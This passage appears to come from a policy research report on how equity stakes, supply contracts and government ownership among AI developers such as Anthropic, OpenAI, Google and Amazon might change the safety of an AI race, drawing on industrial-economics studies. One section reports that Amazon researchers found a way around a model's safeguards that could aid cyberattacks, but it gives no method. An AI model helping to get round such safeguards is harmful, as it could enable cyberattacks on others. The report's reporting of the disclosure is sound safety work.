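Further groups could separate the effect of money from the effects of control and attitudes. In one, each player could veto some of the rival's unsafe steps but would receive none of the rival's winnings. In another, the two players could talk or work together on a task before the race, with no change to the payoffs. A third could pay players a personal bonus for coming first, to test how much of the effect of holding a stake in the rival remains.

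Judging by how much participants varied in the original race, the experiment would need at least 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points in unsafe choices. The true number would be higher because paired players influence each other. With five groups and the original dropout rate of more than a quarter, the researchers would need to recruit over 900 people, about twice as many as Fernández Domingos and Han did.

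## Evidence from other industries with shared ownership

Companies in other industries have owned parts of their competitors for decades, and large investment funds hold shares in several competitors at once. Economists have mostly studied how such owners affect prices, because a company that shares in a rival's profits may not try as hard to win the rival's customers by cutting prices.

A company can take business from a rival by lowering prices or by developing products faster. If shared ownership gives it less reason to do the first, it should also give it less reason to do the second, so evidence that shared ownership harms consumers is some evidence that it could slow an AI race. A slower race would not necessarily be safer, and few of these studies measure anything like safety.

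### Why a stake in a rival softens competition

*The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures* (Reynolds and Snapp, 1986) presents an early model in which companies with stakes in one another produce less in total. This can happen even if the stakes carry no control and the companies never agree to cooperate.

For example, suppose two companies make the same product at a cost of $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they sell between them. If they own no shares in each other, each sells 20 units at a price of $60. If each counts a quarter of the other's profit as its own, each sells about 18.5 units and the price rises to about $63. Each sells less because its extra sales would lower the price for both companies, and it now bears part of the other's loss.

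If only one company holds a 25% stake in the other, the price rises to about $62. The holder's sales fall from 20 to 16.4 units, but those of the company it partly owns rise to 21.8, which offsets half of the cut. An AI developer might likewise speed up when its part-owner slows down. However, volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment were less likely to take an unsafe step after a rival took a safe one.

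Stakes may also help companies keep an agreement not to compete. *The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (Nain and Wang, 2016) describes a disagreement among theorists about this. A company gains less by undercutting a rival that it partly owns, but it is also more reluctant to punish that rival for cheating. One earlier paper concluded that the net effect could go either way. A later one argued that the smaller gain from cheating matters more, so stakes never make collusion harder. If that is also true of AI, stakes would support the mutual pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although the punishment for cheating there would be a dangerous race, which is much harsher than a price war.

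In the model of López and Vives, shared ownership reduces research when little of it leaks to rivals and increases it when a lot does. Companies in the model do research to lower their production costs. One company's research takes business from its rival, but also helps the rival if the findings leak. Shared ownership makes each company take both effects into account.

In a simple version of the model, two companies compete, the price falls steadily as sales rise, and research becomes more expensive the more a company does. Shared ownership then increases research only if more than a third of each company's cost savings also reach its rival. In one example, companies that give a 25% weight to their rival's profits do 8% less research if none of the savings reach the rival and 7% more if 60% do.

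Ownership ties between AI developers could therefore speed up capability research if discoveries spread quickly, for example when researchers change jobs. Safety would benefit most if companies kept their capability research secret but published their safety research, because shared ownership would then discourage capability research and encourage safety research. López and Vives don't model a race or a disaster, so their result covers only how much research companies do, not how carefully they do it.

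### Companies that buy part of a rival

Nain and Wang studied 774 deals announced between 1980 and 2010 in which a company bought less than half of the shares in a competing American manufacturer. After such deals, prices in the industry were 2% higher, allowing for costs, wages, demand and full mergers. Profit margins were 0.7% higher. Both increases appeared only in industries that are hard to enter. Theory predicts this, because in other industries newcomers can undercut companies that raise their prices.

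These comparisons can't show that the stakes caused the increases. A change in demand, for example, might both raise prices and lead companies to invest in their rivals. Nain and Wang therefore looked at share prices around each announcement. Shares in other competitors rose by 0.15% more than expected over two days and by 1.25% over 21 days, while shares in customers fell by 0.35% over two days. Investors seem to have expected higher prices, which would help every seller in the industry and hurt the buyers. The competitors' shares might also have risen because investors expected someone to buy into them next, but that would not explain the customers' losses.

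The average effect is small, and many of the companies also agreed to share technology or develop products together. Nain and Wang found no sign that innovation explained the higher prices, but the industry averages don't separate the effect of a claim on profits from the effect of working together.

The speed of an AI race is more like the pace of innovation in other industries than like their prices. In *Horizontal Minority Stake Acquisitions and Patent Activity*, Feyler, Heim and colleagues (2025) studied deals in which a company buys a minority stake in a competitor. Using patent data from 34 countries for 2001 to 2019, they compared changes over time in the companies involved with changes in similar companies that were not. After the deals, the companies involved received fewer patents, and other inventors cited their patents less often. Feyler and colleagues conclude that minority stakes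 can soften rivalry in innovation as well as in prices.

Earlier preliminary results in *Horizontal Minority Shareholdings and Innovation Incentives* (Feyler, 2023) suggest that when one company buys a minority stake in a competitor, research spending may change more at the target than at the buyer. Over the three years after a deal, the estimated coefficient was −0.20 for targets (p = 0.095) and −0.07 for buyers (p = 0.575). If these are changes in logarithms, as the method suggests, spending fell by about 18% at the targets and 7% at the buyers. The difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error, so it could be chance.

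If the difference is real, it weakens the argument that a stake works by changing the owner's financial incentives. In the 2013 race model with an enmity of 1, a one-way stake lowers the buyer's effective enmity but not the target's, so a larger fall at the target would suggest another cause. The buyer may have used its votes to discourage competing research, or the target may have stopped work that its new part-owner was already doing. The first explanation could not apply to a stake like Google's in Anthropic, which carries no votes.

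Fewer patents also don't necessarily mean more care. A company that does less research might release new products more slowly, but it might also learn less about how to make them safe. The patent counts don't separate research on new products from research on safety.

### The dispute over shared investors

Most of the public debate is about common ownership by investment funds. Much of it started with *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), a study of US airlines. A later review, *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021), describes the study's 2014 draft as potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership reduces competition.

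Azar and colleagues start with the usual measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If two airlines each carry half of the passengers on a route, this is 50² + 50² = 5,000. To account for shared ownership, they then add, for each airline, the product of the two market shares and the weight λ that its managers should give to the other airline's profits. If both weights are 0.4, this adds 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.4 = 2,000. They found that shared ownership of US airlines added ten times the amount of concentration that competition authorities presume is likely to increase market power.

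Fares on individual routes tended to rise over time when this measure of shared ownership rose. The pattern remained when the analysis used only the ownership changes that resulted from a merger of two large fund managers. This is a useful test because the merger increased shared ownership more on some routes than on others, and fares on particular routes were presumably not the reason for the merger.

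*Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the link with fares came from the market shares in the measure, not from the parts that describe ownership and control. In the example above, if one airline grew from 50% to 80% of the route, the ownership part of the measure would fall from 2,000 to 1,280 even if nobody bought or sold any stock. Whatever caused the airline to grow might also have changed its fares.

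In their placebo test, Dennis and colleagues had tried to hold market shares fixed. In *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu reply that the placebo was strongly correlated with market shares, because the data don't cover the same airlines and routes in every period. Using what they consider a valid placebo, they find that changes in ownership do predict changes in fares, and that their original estimates were too low. Dennis and colleagues published a further rebuttal in 2022.

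Evidence from breakfast cereals favours those who doubt that shared ownership weakens competition. Four companies sell about 85% of American cereal, according to the public radio station KAZU (2021), and three large fund managers each own around 5% of each company. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) tested whether managers set prices to maximise only their own company's profits or also count their shareholders' stakes in rivals. Given the same prices and sales, the two theories imply different production costs, and the costs implied by the correct theory should be unrelated to factors that don't affect costs. The theory in which managers ignore their rivals' profits fitted the data better. The test had a good chance of finding an effect, since prices would have been much higher if managers had counted their shareholders'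 stakes in rivals.

Kini, Lee and Shen's *Common Institutional Ownership and Product Market Threats* (2024) also used mergers between financial institutions, this time to study many companies. It found that more common ownership generally led to more product development, more investment and more competitive product markets. This fits López and Vives's prediction for industries in which knowledge spreads easily. If AI is such an industry, funds that own shares in several developers might speed up the race.

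These results are less informative about one AI company's stake in another than about investment funds. Common ownership can change a company's behaviour only if the fund's interests influence the managers in some way. A company that owns part of its rival gains directly when the rival does well, and its managers can see the gain in the company's own accounts. The findings of Dennis and colleagues on airlines and Feyler and colleagues on minority stakes could therefore both be correct. Current evidence suggests that effects are more likely when a competitor itself owns the shares, although the evidence on such stakes comes from fewer studies and has faced less critical scrutiny.

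### Pay as the missing link

Even if fund managers rarely tell companies to compete less, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* that their holdings could affect ticket prices through managers' pay. A shareholder with a large stake in one company wants its managers to gain a lot when the company does well. A shareholder that also owns its competitors has less reason to demand this, or to object when managers make their own jobs easier. Managers with weaker incentives do less to cut costs, and higher costs lead to higher prices. This can happen without anyone discussing prices or even knowing about the effect.

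In line with this account, managers' wealth depends less on their company's performance when its shareholders own more of its competitors. To test whether ownership was the cause, Antón and colleagues used a mutual fund trading scandal, which changed who owned which companies for reasons unrelated to managers' pay.

Weaker incentives might slow an AI developer without making it take more precautions. Suppose a chief executive would receive $100 million if the company won a race safely, $20 million if a rival did, and nothing after a disaster. The executive's enmity is (100 − 20)/(100 − 0) = 0.8. Halving every payment leaves enmity at 0.8, because the executive has half as much to gain from winning and half as much to lose from a disaster. The executive might then put less effort into both the race and preventing accidents.

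Pay would reduce enmity if it rewarded the executive when a rival succeeded. For example, enmity would fall to 0.4 if the executive received $60 million for a rival's safe victory. A company could do this by paying its managers partly in shares of the whole industry. Antón and colleagues studied how strongly managers' pay depends on their own company's performance, so their evidence doesn't show whether companies with common owners reward managers for their rivals' success.

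### Joint research at SEMATECH

Competitors can also share research without owning parts of each other. In 1987, 14 American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The US government paid almost half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, up to $15 million, and members lent the consortium more than half of its 400 technical staff. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members could still do any research they liked on their own.

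*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considers two reasons for companies to join a research consortium. The consortium might commit members to research that benefits all of them but that each would otherwise leave to the others, which would raise their total spending. Or it might keep them from duplicating each other's work, which would lower their spending.

One study compared the research spending of six SEMATECH members with that of 65 other semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993. Membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 percentage points of sales. Without SEMATECH, these six would have spent about 12% of sales on research in 1991, instead of 10.6%. The difference was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

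The fall in spending may not have slowed progress. Irwin and Klenow interpret it as a gain in efficiency, with members acquiring the same knowledge for less money. If three AI companies would each have spent $1 billion on the same experiment but run it together instead, their combined spending falls by $2 billion and they get the result just as soon. They could also use the savings to move faster. From 1992, one of SEMATECH's aims was to shorten the time between generations of chip technology.

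A later reanalysis by Flamm and Wang, *SEMATECH Revisited*, casts doubt on the numbers. They found that the original paper had swapped two sets of results, and they could not reproduce most of its standard errors. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. Flamm and Wang corrected these problems, added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates still varied widely. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

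They also explain how sharing can increase research. Suppose two companies each need to spend $60 million on preliminary work and then $30 million on a product that would earn $80 million. Neither would start alone, because it would lose $10 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million in total and makes a $20 million profit, so both go ahead. A joint venture on AI infrastructure or basic safety methods could likewise make it profitable to build new systems that no company would build alone. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a similar danger in sharing safety research.

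SEMATECH shows that fierce competitors can run a joint research organisation for years. Three members left by early 1993, complaining that it had begun giving money to equipment makers instead of developing better ways to make chips. But after the government stopped paying in 1996, the remaining members contributed more than before, presumably because they thought it was worth the money.

SEMATECH's members also had a common opponent. American companies created it because they were losing customers to Japanese producers, and in 1988 it turned away a Japanese company that wanted to join. Foreign chipmakers began joining its projects only in the second half of the 1990s, after the American industry had recovered. A joint venture between American AI companies might likewise improve relations among its members while helping them race against China.

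### Harms to people outside the industry

Unlike a company with a stake in one rival, an investor that owns a little of every company in the economy has some reason to care about harm outside the industry. When one company causes damage, the investor's other companies may lose money as a result.

Suppose a company could save $100 million by skipping a safety measure, at an expected cost of $300 million to companies in other industries. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain $5 million and lose $15 million, so it should want the company to keep the measure. A fund that owned only the company and its direct competitors would want the company to skip it. Neither fund would count a further $1 billion of harm to people who own no shares. For AI, this suggests that a pension fund invested in the whole economy is a better owner than a rival developer, at least if the fund acts on its interests.

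There is some evidence that an airline's fares depend on what else its owners own. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares were higher when the same investors owned several airlines, but lower when an airline's investors also owned companies in other industries. We would expect this if owners with broader holdings cared about the airline's effect on the rest of the economy. Holdings by the three largest fund managers were associated with lower fares, while shared holdings by other investors were associated with higher fares. This research covers the same industry as the disputed airline study, so it may share some of that study's problems.

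Evidence on safety is thinner. *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats*, a 2022 study, found that companies with more common owners did better on corporate social responsibility, which includes environmental protection and worker safety. The proposed reason is that one company's misconduct can damage its whole industry's reputation, so an investor with shares in several competitors wants all of them to behave well. This reputational damage is the nearest parallel to the hazard externality in AI. But social responsibility is so broad that a company can improve its record without having fewer accidents.

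Studies of workplace injuries measure accidents more directly, but they cover institutional investors in general, not investors with stakes in competing companies specifically. Some link higher institutional ownership to fewer injuries, whereas *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* found that injuries and illnesses increased at companies that such investors had pressed to change. A large, influential shareholder is evidently not enough to make a company safer, because it may use its influence to demand lower costs.

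Shared owners can also benefit at other people's expense. In research summarised by ProMarket, Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues found that companies competing for the same workers developed more automation technology and hired more slowly when they had investors in common. Shared ownership increased innovation, but of a kind that was bad for workers. It might similarly lead AI developers to cooperate on whatever is most profitable for them as a group, which could be lobbying against safety rules.

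Restraint that is good for the public can also look like a cartel. In Texas v. BlackRock, three large investment companies are accused of using their minority stakes in competing coal producers to restrict competition, as the law firm Rödl & Partner (2026) reports. If the accusation is true, the investors raised coal prices and reduced pollution by the same means. Shared owners who persuaded AI developers to slow down would be doing something similar.

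None of these industries faces a shared hazard like the one in the race models. An airline that competes too hard loses money, and its rivals can recover from a price war. The studies can therefore test whether companies compete less for a prize they share, but not whether shared ownership makes them more careful about a common disaster. In Gan's scenario, the contest for the prize makes up most of the hurdle, so evidence about competition would address most of the problem. But nobody has measured how strong that contest is.

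Nuclear power would be a better comparison, because an accident at one plant can lead governments to close others, as Germany did after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Researchers could test whether plants had fewer safety violations after their owners acquired stakes in other nuclear operators. They would have to account for the expertise an experienced operator brings, which could improve safety even if the new owner cared only about its own plants.

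## Ownership stakes between AI developers in 2026

By late 2026, several large technology companies owned parts of AI developers they competed with. They also supplied those developers with computing power and resold their models, which makes it hard to tell how the shares alone affect anyone's behaviour.

### Who owns Anthropic

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, Amazon's stake $161 billion and Google's $147 billion. Lichtenberg reports that the two companies had invested a combined total of roughly $51 billion. Each owns more than Anthropic's seven co-founders, who together hold about 12.8%, according to Siegler (2026), in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*.

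Anthropic's contracts limit how much these partners can own. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's limit is 15%. Google bought about $10 billion of new shares when Anthropic listed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes terms under which Google would have received fewer shares, and a note (a form of debt) for the rest, if the purchase had taken it over a contractual threshold.

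Amazon already holds Anthropic notes, which it can convert into shares only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%. The notes gain value as Anthropic's shares do, and Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion loss in Anthropic's accounts to the rising value of the company's notes. Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is therefore probably closer to 24% than to 15%.

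Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. They become ordinary voting shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the last filing before the listing, Amazon's shares made up about 34% of the non-voting class and 14.7% of all Anthropic's stock, which implies that about 43% of the stock had no vote.

The co-founders' special share gives them a majority of the votes on general matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

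The co-founders would need large investments in a rival to have much financial reason to welcome its success. Under the Salop–O'Brien formula, owners who control a company and hold 12.8% of it would have to own about 1.3% of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to give Google's profits even a tenth of the weight they give their own company's.

### Who owns OpenAI

Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) estimates that a funding round in early 2026 reduced this to about 23%. In the same round, Amazon invested $15 billion and promised another $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was on course to own about 13% of OpenAI.

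The table lists the main stakes that competitors and suppliers hold in the two developers. The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Anthropic's prospectus, and the others are Siegler's estimates.

| Holder | Company partly owned | Date | Size of stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | November 2026 | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes converted | None |
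| Google | Anthropic | November 2026 | 13.4% | None |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | November 2026 | 2.5–3.5% | Probably none |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | November 2026 | About 1.5% | Probably none |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | March 2026 | About 23% | Not a controlling stake |
| Amazon | OpenAI | March 2026 | 1.8%, rising to 5.9% if it invests the full $50 billion | Not a controlling stake |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4% | Not a controlling stake |

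All these stakes appear to be one-way. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are also common owners of direct competitors, since each owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia mainly supplies chips and gains from the success of almost any developer that buys them.

Alphabet may also have an indirect stake in a third developer, xAI, which makes the Grok models. The rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, and Google and the fund manager Fidelity together bought just under 10% of SpaceX in 2015. Later share sales will have diluted any stake Alphabet has kept.

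Besides owning shares in OpenAI, Microsoft uses its technology and sells it cloud services. When OpenAI restructured, the two companies announced that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). One analysis attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI (reported by Corden, 2026, in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

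Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology should reduce its enmity, because it can sell products based on OpenAI's models even if its own are worse. But the 2025 agreement also left Microsoft free to pursue artificial general intelligence by itself or with other partners. OpenAI has no similar right to use Microsoft's models.

### Contracts that share money without shares

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, even if it doesn't use all the computing power it pays for. It also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Anthropic is renting capacity in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres, according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, an Anthropic investor.

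A fixed payment from a customer can lower a supplier's enmity, even though the payment doesn't grow when the customer wins. Suppose a supplier with an enmity of 1 has a contract worth 0.1 on the race model's scale. The customer pays no matter who wins the race, but not after a disaster. Winning is then worth 1.1 to the supplier, losing 0.1 and a disaster 0, so its effective enmity is 1/1.1 = 0.91. A 10% stake in the customer would lower it to 0.90. The contract gives the supplier more to lose from a disaster, while the stake makes losing the race less bad for the supplier.

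The contract helps less if a customer that lost the race couldn't pay. The deal also slows SpaceX and speeds up Anthropic, because SpaceX can't train its own models on computers that Anthropic is using. In the 2013 model, that makes the race safer if Anthropic is already ahead and more dangerous if it is catching up.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bill their cloud customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% three years earlier, Lichtenberg reports. Because the fees rise with Claude's sales, they give the cloud companies a small stake in Anthropic's success, much as equity does.

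Anthropic's prospectus describes the three companies as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to predict or reduce. The companies might give priority to their own computing needs, or to those of other developers they have invested in. A supplier can therefore influence how fast Anthropic works without a vote, although Anthropic's contracts limit this influence.

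### What the model predicts for Google and Anthropic

Suppose Google's enmity towards Anthropic is 1 and comes entirely from money. A 13.4% share of Anthropic's prize lowers that enmity to 0.87. If Google is 0.2 behind Anthropic in capability and both companies' capabilities are public, Anthropic can raise its safety level from 0.20 to 0.23. If Google is 0.2 ahead, it still has to choose a safety level of 0.20, because its stake doesn't reduce Anthropic's enmity.

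If Google and Anthropic both start with an enmity of 0.5, the stake slightly raises the leader's safety level, from 0.40 to 0.46 if Anthropic is ahead and to 0.43 if Google is ahead.

Amazon's larger financial interest should have more effect. A claim on 23.6% of Anthropic's prize would lower Amazon's enmity from 1 to 0.76. If Amazon and Anthropic were the only two competitors and Amazon were always behind, the risk of disaster would fall from 67% to 57%. With a 14.6% claim, the risk would fall only to 61%.

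But Anthropic has rivals other than Google. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead might not last. OpenAI is not known to own any of Anthropic. If OpenAI is as close behind as Google, Anthropic still has to deter OpenAI, so Google's stake doesn't let Anthropic be more careful.

Suppose the race is worth $1 trillion to the winner, and Google could raise its chance of beating Anthropic by 10 percentage points by cutting its safety tests short to save three months. Without its stake in Anthropic, Google would gain $100 billion on average from doing so. With the stake, Google would receive $134 billion if Anthropic won, so the average gain falls to $87 billion. The stake changes Google's decision only if Google thinks the extra risk of disaster would cost it between $87 billion and $100 billion.

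This calculation assumes that Google's managers value a dollar from Anthropic as much as a dollar from Google. The stakes may be too small a part of the owners' business to affect managers much. Siegler values Amazon at $3 trillion, so its Anthropic shares make up about 5% of that. If Anthropic's value rose by 10%, an executive paid in Amazon shares would gain only about 0.5%.

The purchases also give Anthropic money to speed up. The listing raised $81.3 billion, and the private placement that Google joined raised another $26 billion. Google's $10 billion was about 9% of the total, and other investors might have provided the money if Google had not. But if Google is ahead in the race, even a slightly smaller lead would make it less safe.

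### Have the owners behaved differently?

There is little sign that owning part of Anthropic has slowed Google down. By June 2026 Google had held a stake of roughly 14% for more than a year, yet it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure, more than twice the roughly $33 billion it has put into Anthropic. Google might have spent even more without the stake, but any such effect was too small to stop a huge expansion.

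Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are the best-documented case of how a company treats an AI developer it partly owns, and Amazon helped cause Anthropic serious trouble. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, an AI model, on 9 June 2026. Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards that they thought could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

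On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. The next day, the Commerce Department banned Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 without the department's approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline that evening. They returned on 1 July.

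Amazon's chief executive reported the problem even though Amazon stood to lose money as a result. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion at the time, so if Amazon had a 15% interest, each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it about $1.4 billion. Amazon also earned fees from selling Claude.

Amazon's concerns are consistent with the race model. A company that owns part of a rival loses money if the rival causes a disaster, so it has a reason to want dangerous flaws fixed. Amazon's spokesperson described it as a cloud provider that governments consult about security, and it may also have been acting in that role. Less flatteringly, Amazon may not have minded causing trouble for a competitor. Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models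 before US government’s crackdown* (2026), so Amazon might have done the same without owning any shares.

The case suggests that a rival can improve safety by testing a company's models, whatever the rival's financial interest. Amazon's researchers found a flaw that Anthropic had apparently missed or underrated, although Anthropic said users could get the same results from other available models. Experts disagreed about whether the government's response was sensible. If it was excessive, the case also shows that a rival's warning can do a developer far more damage than the flaw justifies.

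Microsoft partly owns both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Parekh's *Then There Were Two* cites a warning that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave business customers about leading AI developers, including those two. Microsoft presumably wants those customers to depend on Microsoft instead. It can gain from OpenAI's success and still try to keep as much of the profit as possible for itself.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic supports slowing the most advanced AI development only if the whole industry does so. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what other developers do, and neither position depends on who owns its shares.

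None of this tests whether the stakes make AI safer. Companies report their gains from the shares, but they don't report safety spending in a way that lets researchers compare it before and after a purchase. Researchers could instead check whether the time companies spent testing models before release changed as Amazon's and Google's stakes grew. They would need to allow for the models' steady improvement, which might lead companies to test for longer anyway.

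### Other reasons to buy a stake

Siegler sees the stakes as hedges, which pay off if the owner's own AI projects fail. This fits the race model, in which a stake lowers enmity by making it less bad for the owner to lose the race. The owner's incentives are the same whether it bought the shares to make the race safer or to protect itself. Amazon's investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI hedge against more outcomes than shares in only one of them would.

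Another explanation is that the stakes help cloud companies win customers. Google has put about $33 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, nearly four times as much. Anthropic's promised spending with Amazon is about six times Amazon's investment. Some of the investment therefore returns to the investor as sales. This weakens the case that the stakes encourage caution, because a company that sells computing power earns more when its customers train bigger models and serve more users. In Gan's model, more computing power for research makes the race faster and more dangerous, so a supplier would profit directly from a faster race.

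Stakes can also come with access to a rival's technology. Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Information. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Google and Amazon did not get Anthropic's weights. But Anthropic's prospectus says the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and might learn things about its operations that help them compete.

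In the 2013 model, access to a rival's weights matters more for safety than access to its prices because it can shrink the capability gap much more. Suppose Microsoft is 0.2 behind OpenAI, has an enmity of 1 and owns 23% of OpenAI. When capabilities are public, the stake lets OpenAI raise its safety level from 0.20 to 0.26. If Microsoft also learns enough from OpenAI's technology to halve the gap, OpenAI's safety level falls to 0.13, below the 0.20 it would have been without the stake.

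The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into the partnerships that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had formed with AI developers. Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reports that Khan wanted to know whether the three companies demanded board seats, exclusive deals or spending on their cloud services in return for their investments.

The FTC staff's January 2025 report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and varying rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers,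 and give the investors sensitive information that their competitors lacked.

The FTC was concerned about competition rather than disasters, but its findings are relevant to both. An investor with consultation rights could ask for more tests or for an earlier release. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Khan told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Google has a conflict of interest between its duty to promote Gemini and its stake in Claude, and the stake would make the race safer only if that conflict affected Google's decisions.

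### The US government as a shareholder

Public listings make it easier for investment funds to own several AI developers at once, and Axios expects most institutional investors to do so. Their influence at Anthropic will be limited because the founders control a majority of the general votes. In 2026, politicians and executives also discussed the US government as a common owner, which would have much more power than the funds.

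Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months. Tom's Hardware described a version in which the government would receive 5% of every leading developer. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would require the biggest AI companies to give half of their shares to a public fund. According to Quartz, the fund would have board seats and votes.

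President Trump said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in AI developers. His administration had already acquired shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing companies, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). It obtained 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under an existing law that funds American chip production. A stake in AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

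The effect of a government stake in competing developers would depend heavily on its size and the votes attached to it. Suppose the government owns half of each of two developers, a different founder owns the other half of each, and votes match shares. By the Salop–O'Brien formula, each developer's managers would give the rival's profits a weight of 0.5 relative to their own, which would halve an enmity that came entirely from money. If the government owned 5% of each, the founders 20% and many small investors the rest, the weight would be only 0.06. If the government's stakes carried no votes or other influence, the weight would be 0 regardless of their size.

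Unlike a competitor that owns shares, a government also has reasons to care about people who would suffer in a disaster but own no part of the industry. It could use its shareholder votes to make developers take the hazard externality into account. But ownership would give it a reason to favour faster development. Sanders's office valued the proposed fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. That would cost about $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. Voters who relied on the payments might object to rules that reduced AI companies' profits.

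Some investors suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to win favour with the administration. One, who had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that the proposal was a "political move". If that is right, a stake could weaken the government as a regulator, because it would profit from the companies it had to restrict. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposed government stakes but admitted that Sanders's proposal appealed even to some conservatives, according to Ma (2026).

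The government doesn't need shares to control developers or to collect some of their profits. The Financial Express also describes proposals to put government representatives on company boards, which could provide only control, and to impose targeted taxes on the industry, which could provide only money. The ban on foreign access to Fable 5 took effect within hours, although the government had no stake in Anthropic.

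## Mergers, joint governance and competition law among AI companies

Google and Anthropic still decide separately how careful to be, whatever the size of Google's stake in Anthropic. Competitors could make some of these decisions together by merging, setting up a shared safety body or agreeing to slow down at the same time. This could make a race safer even if they disliked each other as much as before. But competition law restricts what rivals may decide together, and it is strictest about some of the agreements that might help most.

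### Promises and offers to a rival

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its Charter, a statement of principles it published in 2018. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI here means AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

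*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that OpenAI has not defined most of these terms, so it is hard to tell when the promise would apply. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) still described the promise as a current commitment in March 2026, after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. But investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank might object if OpenAI helped a competitor and got nothing in return.

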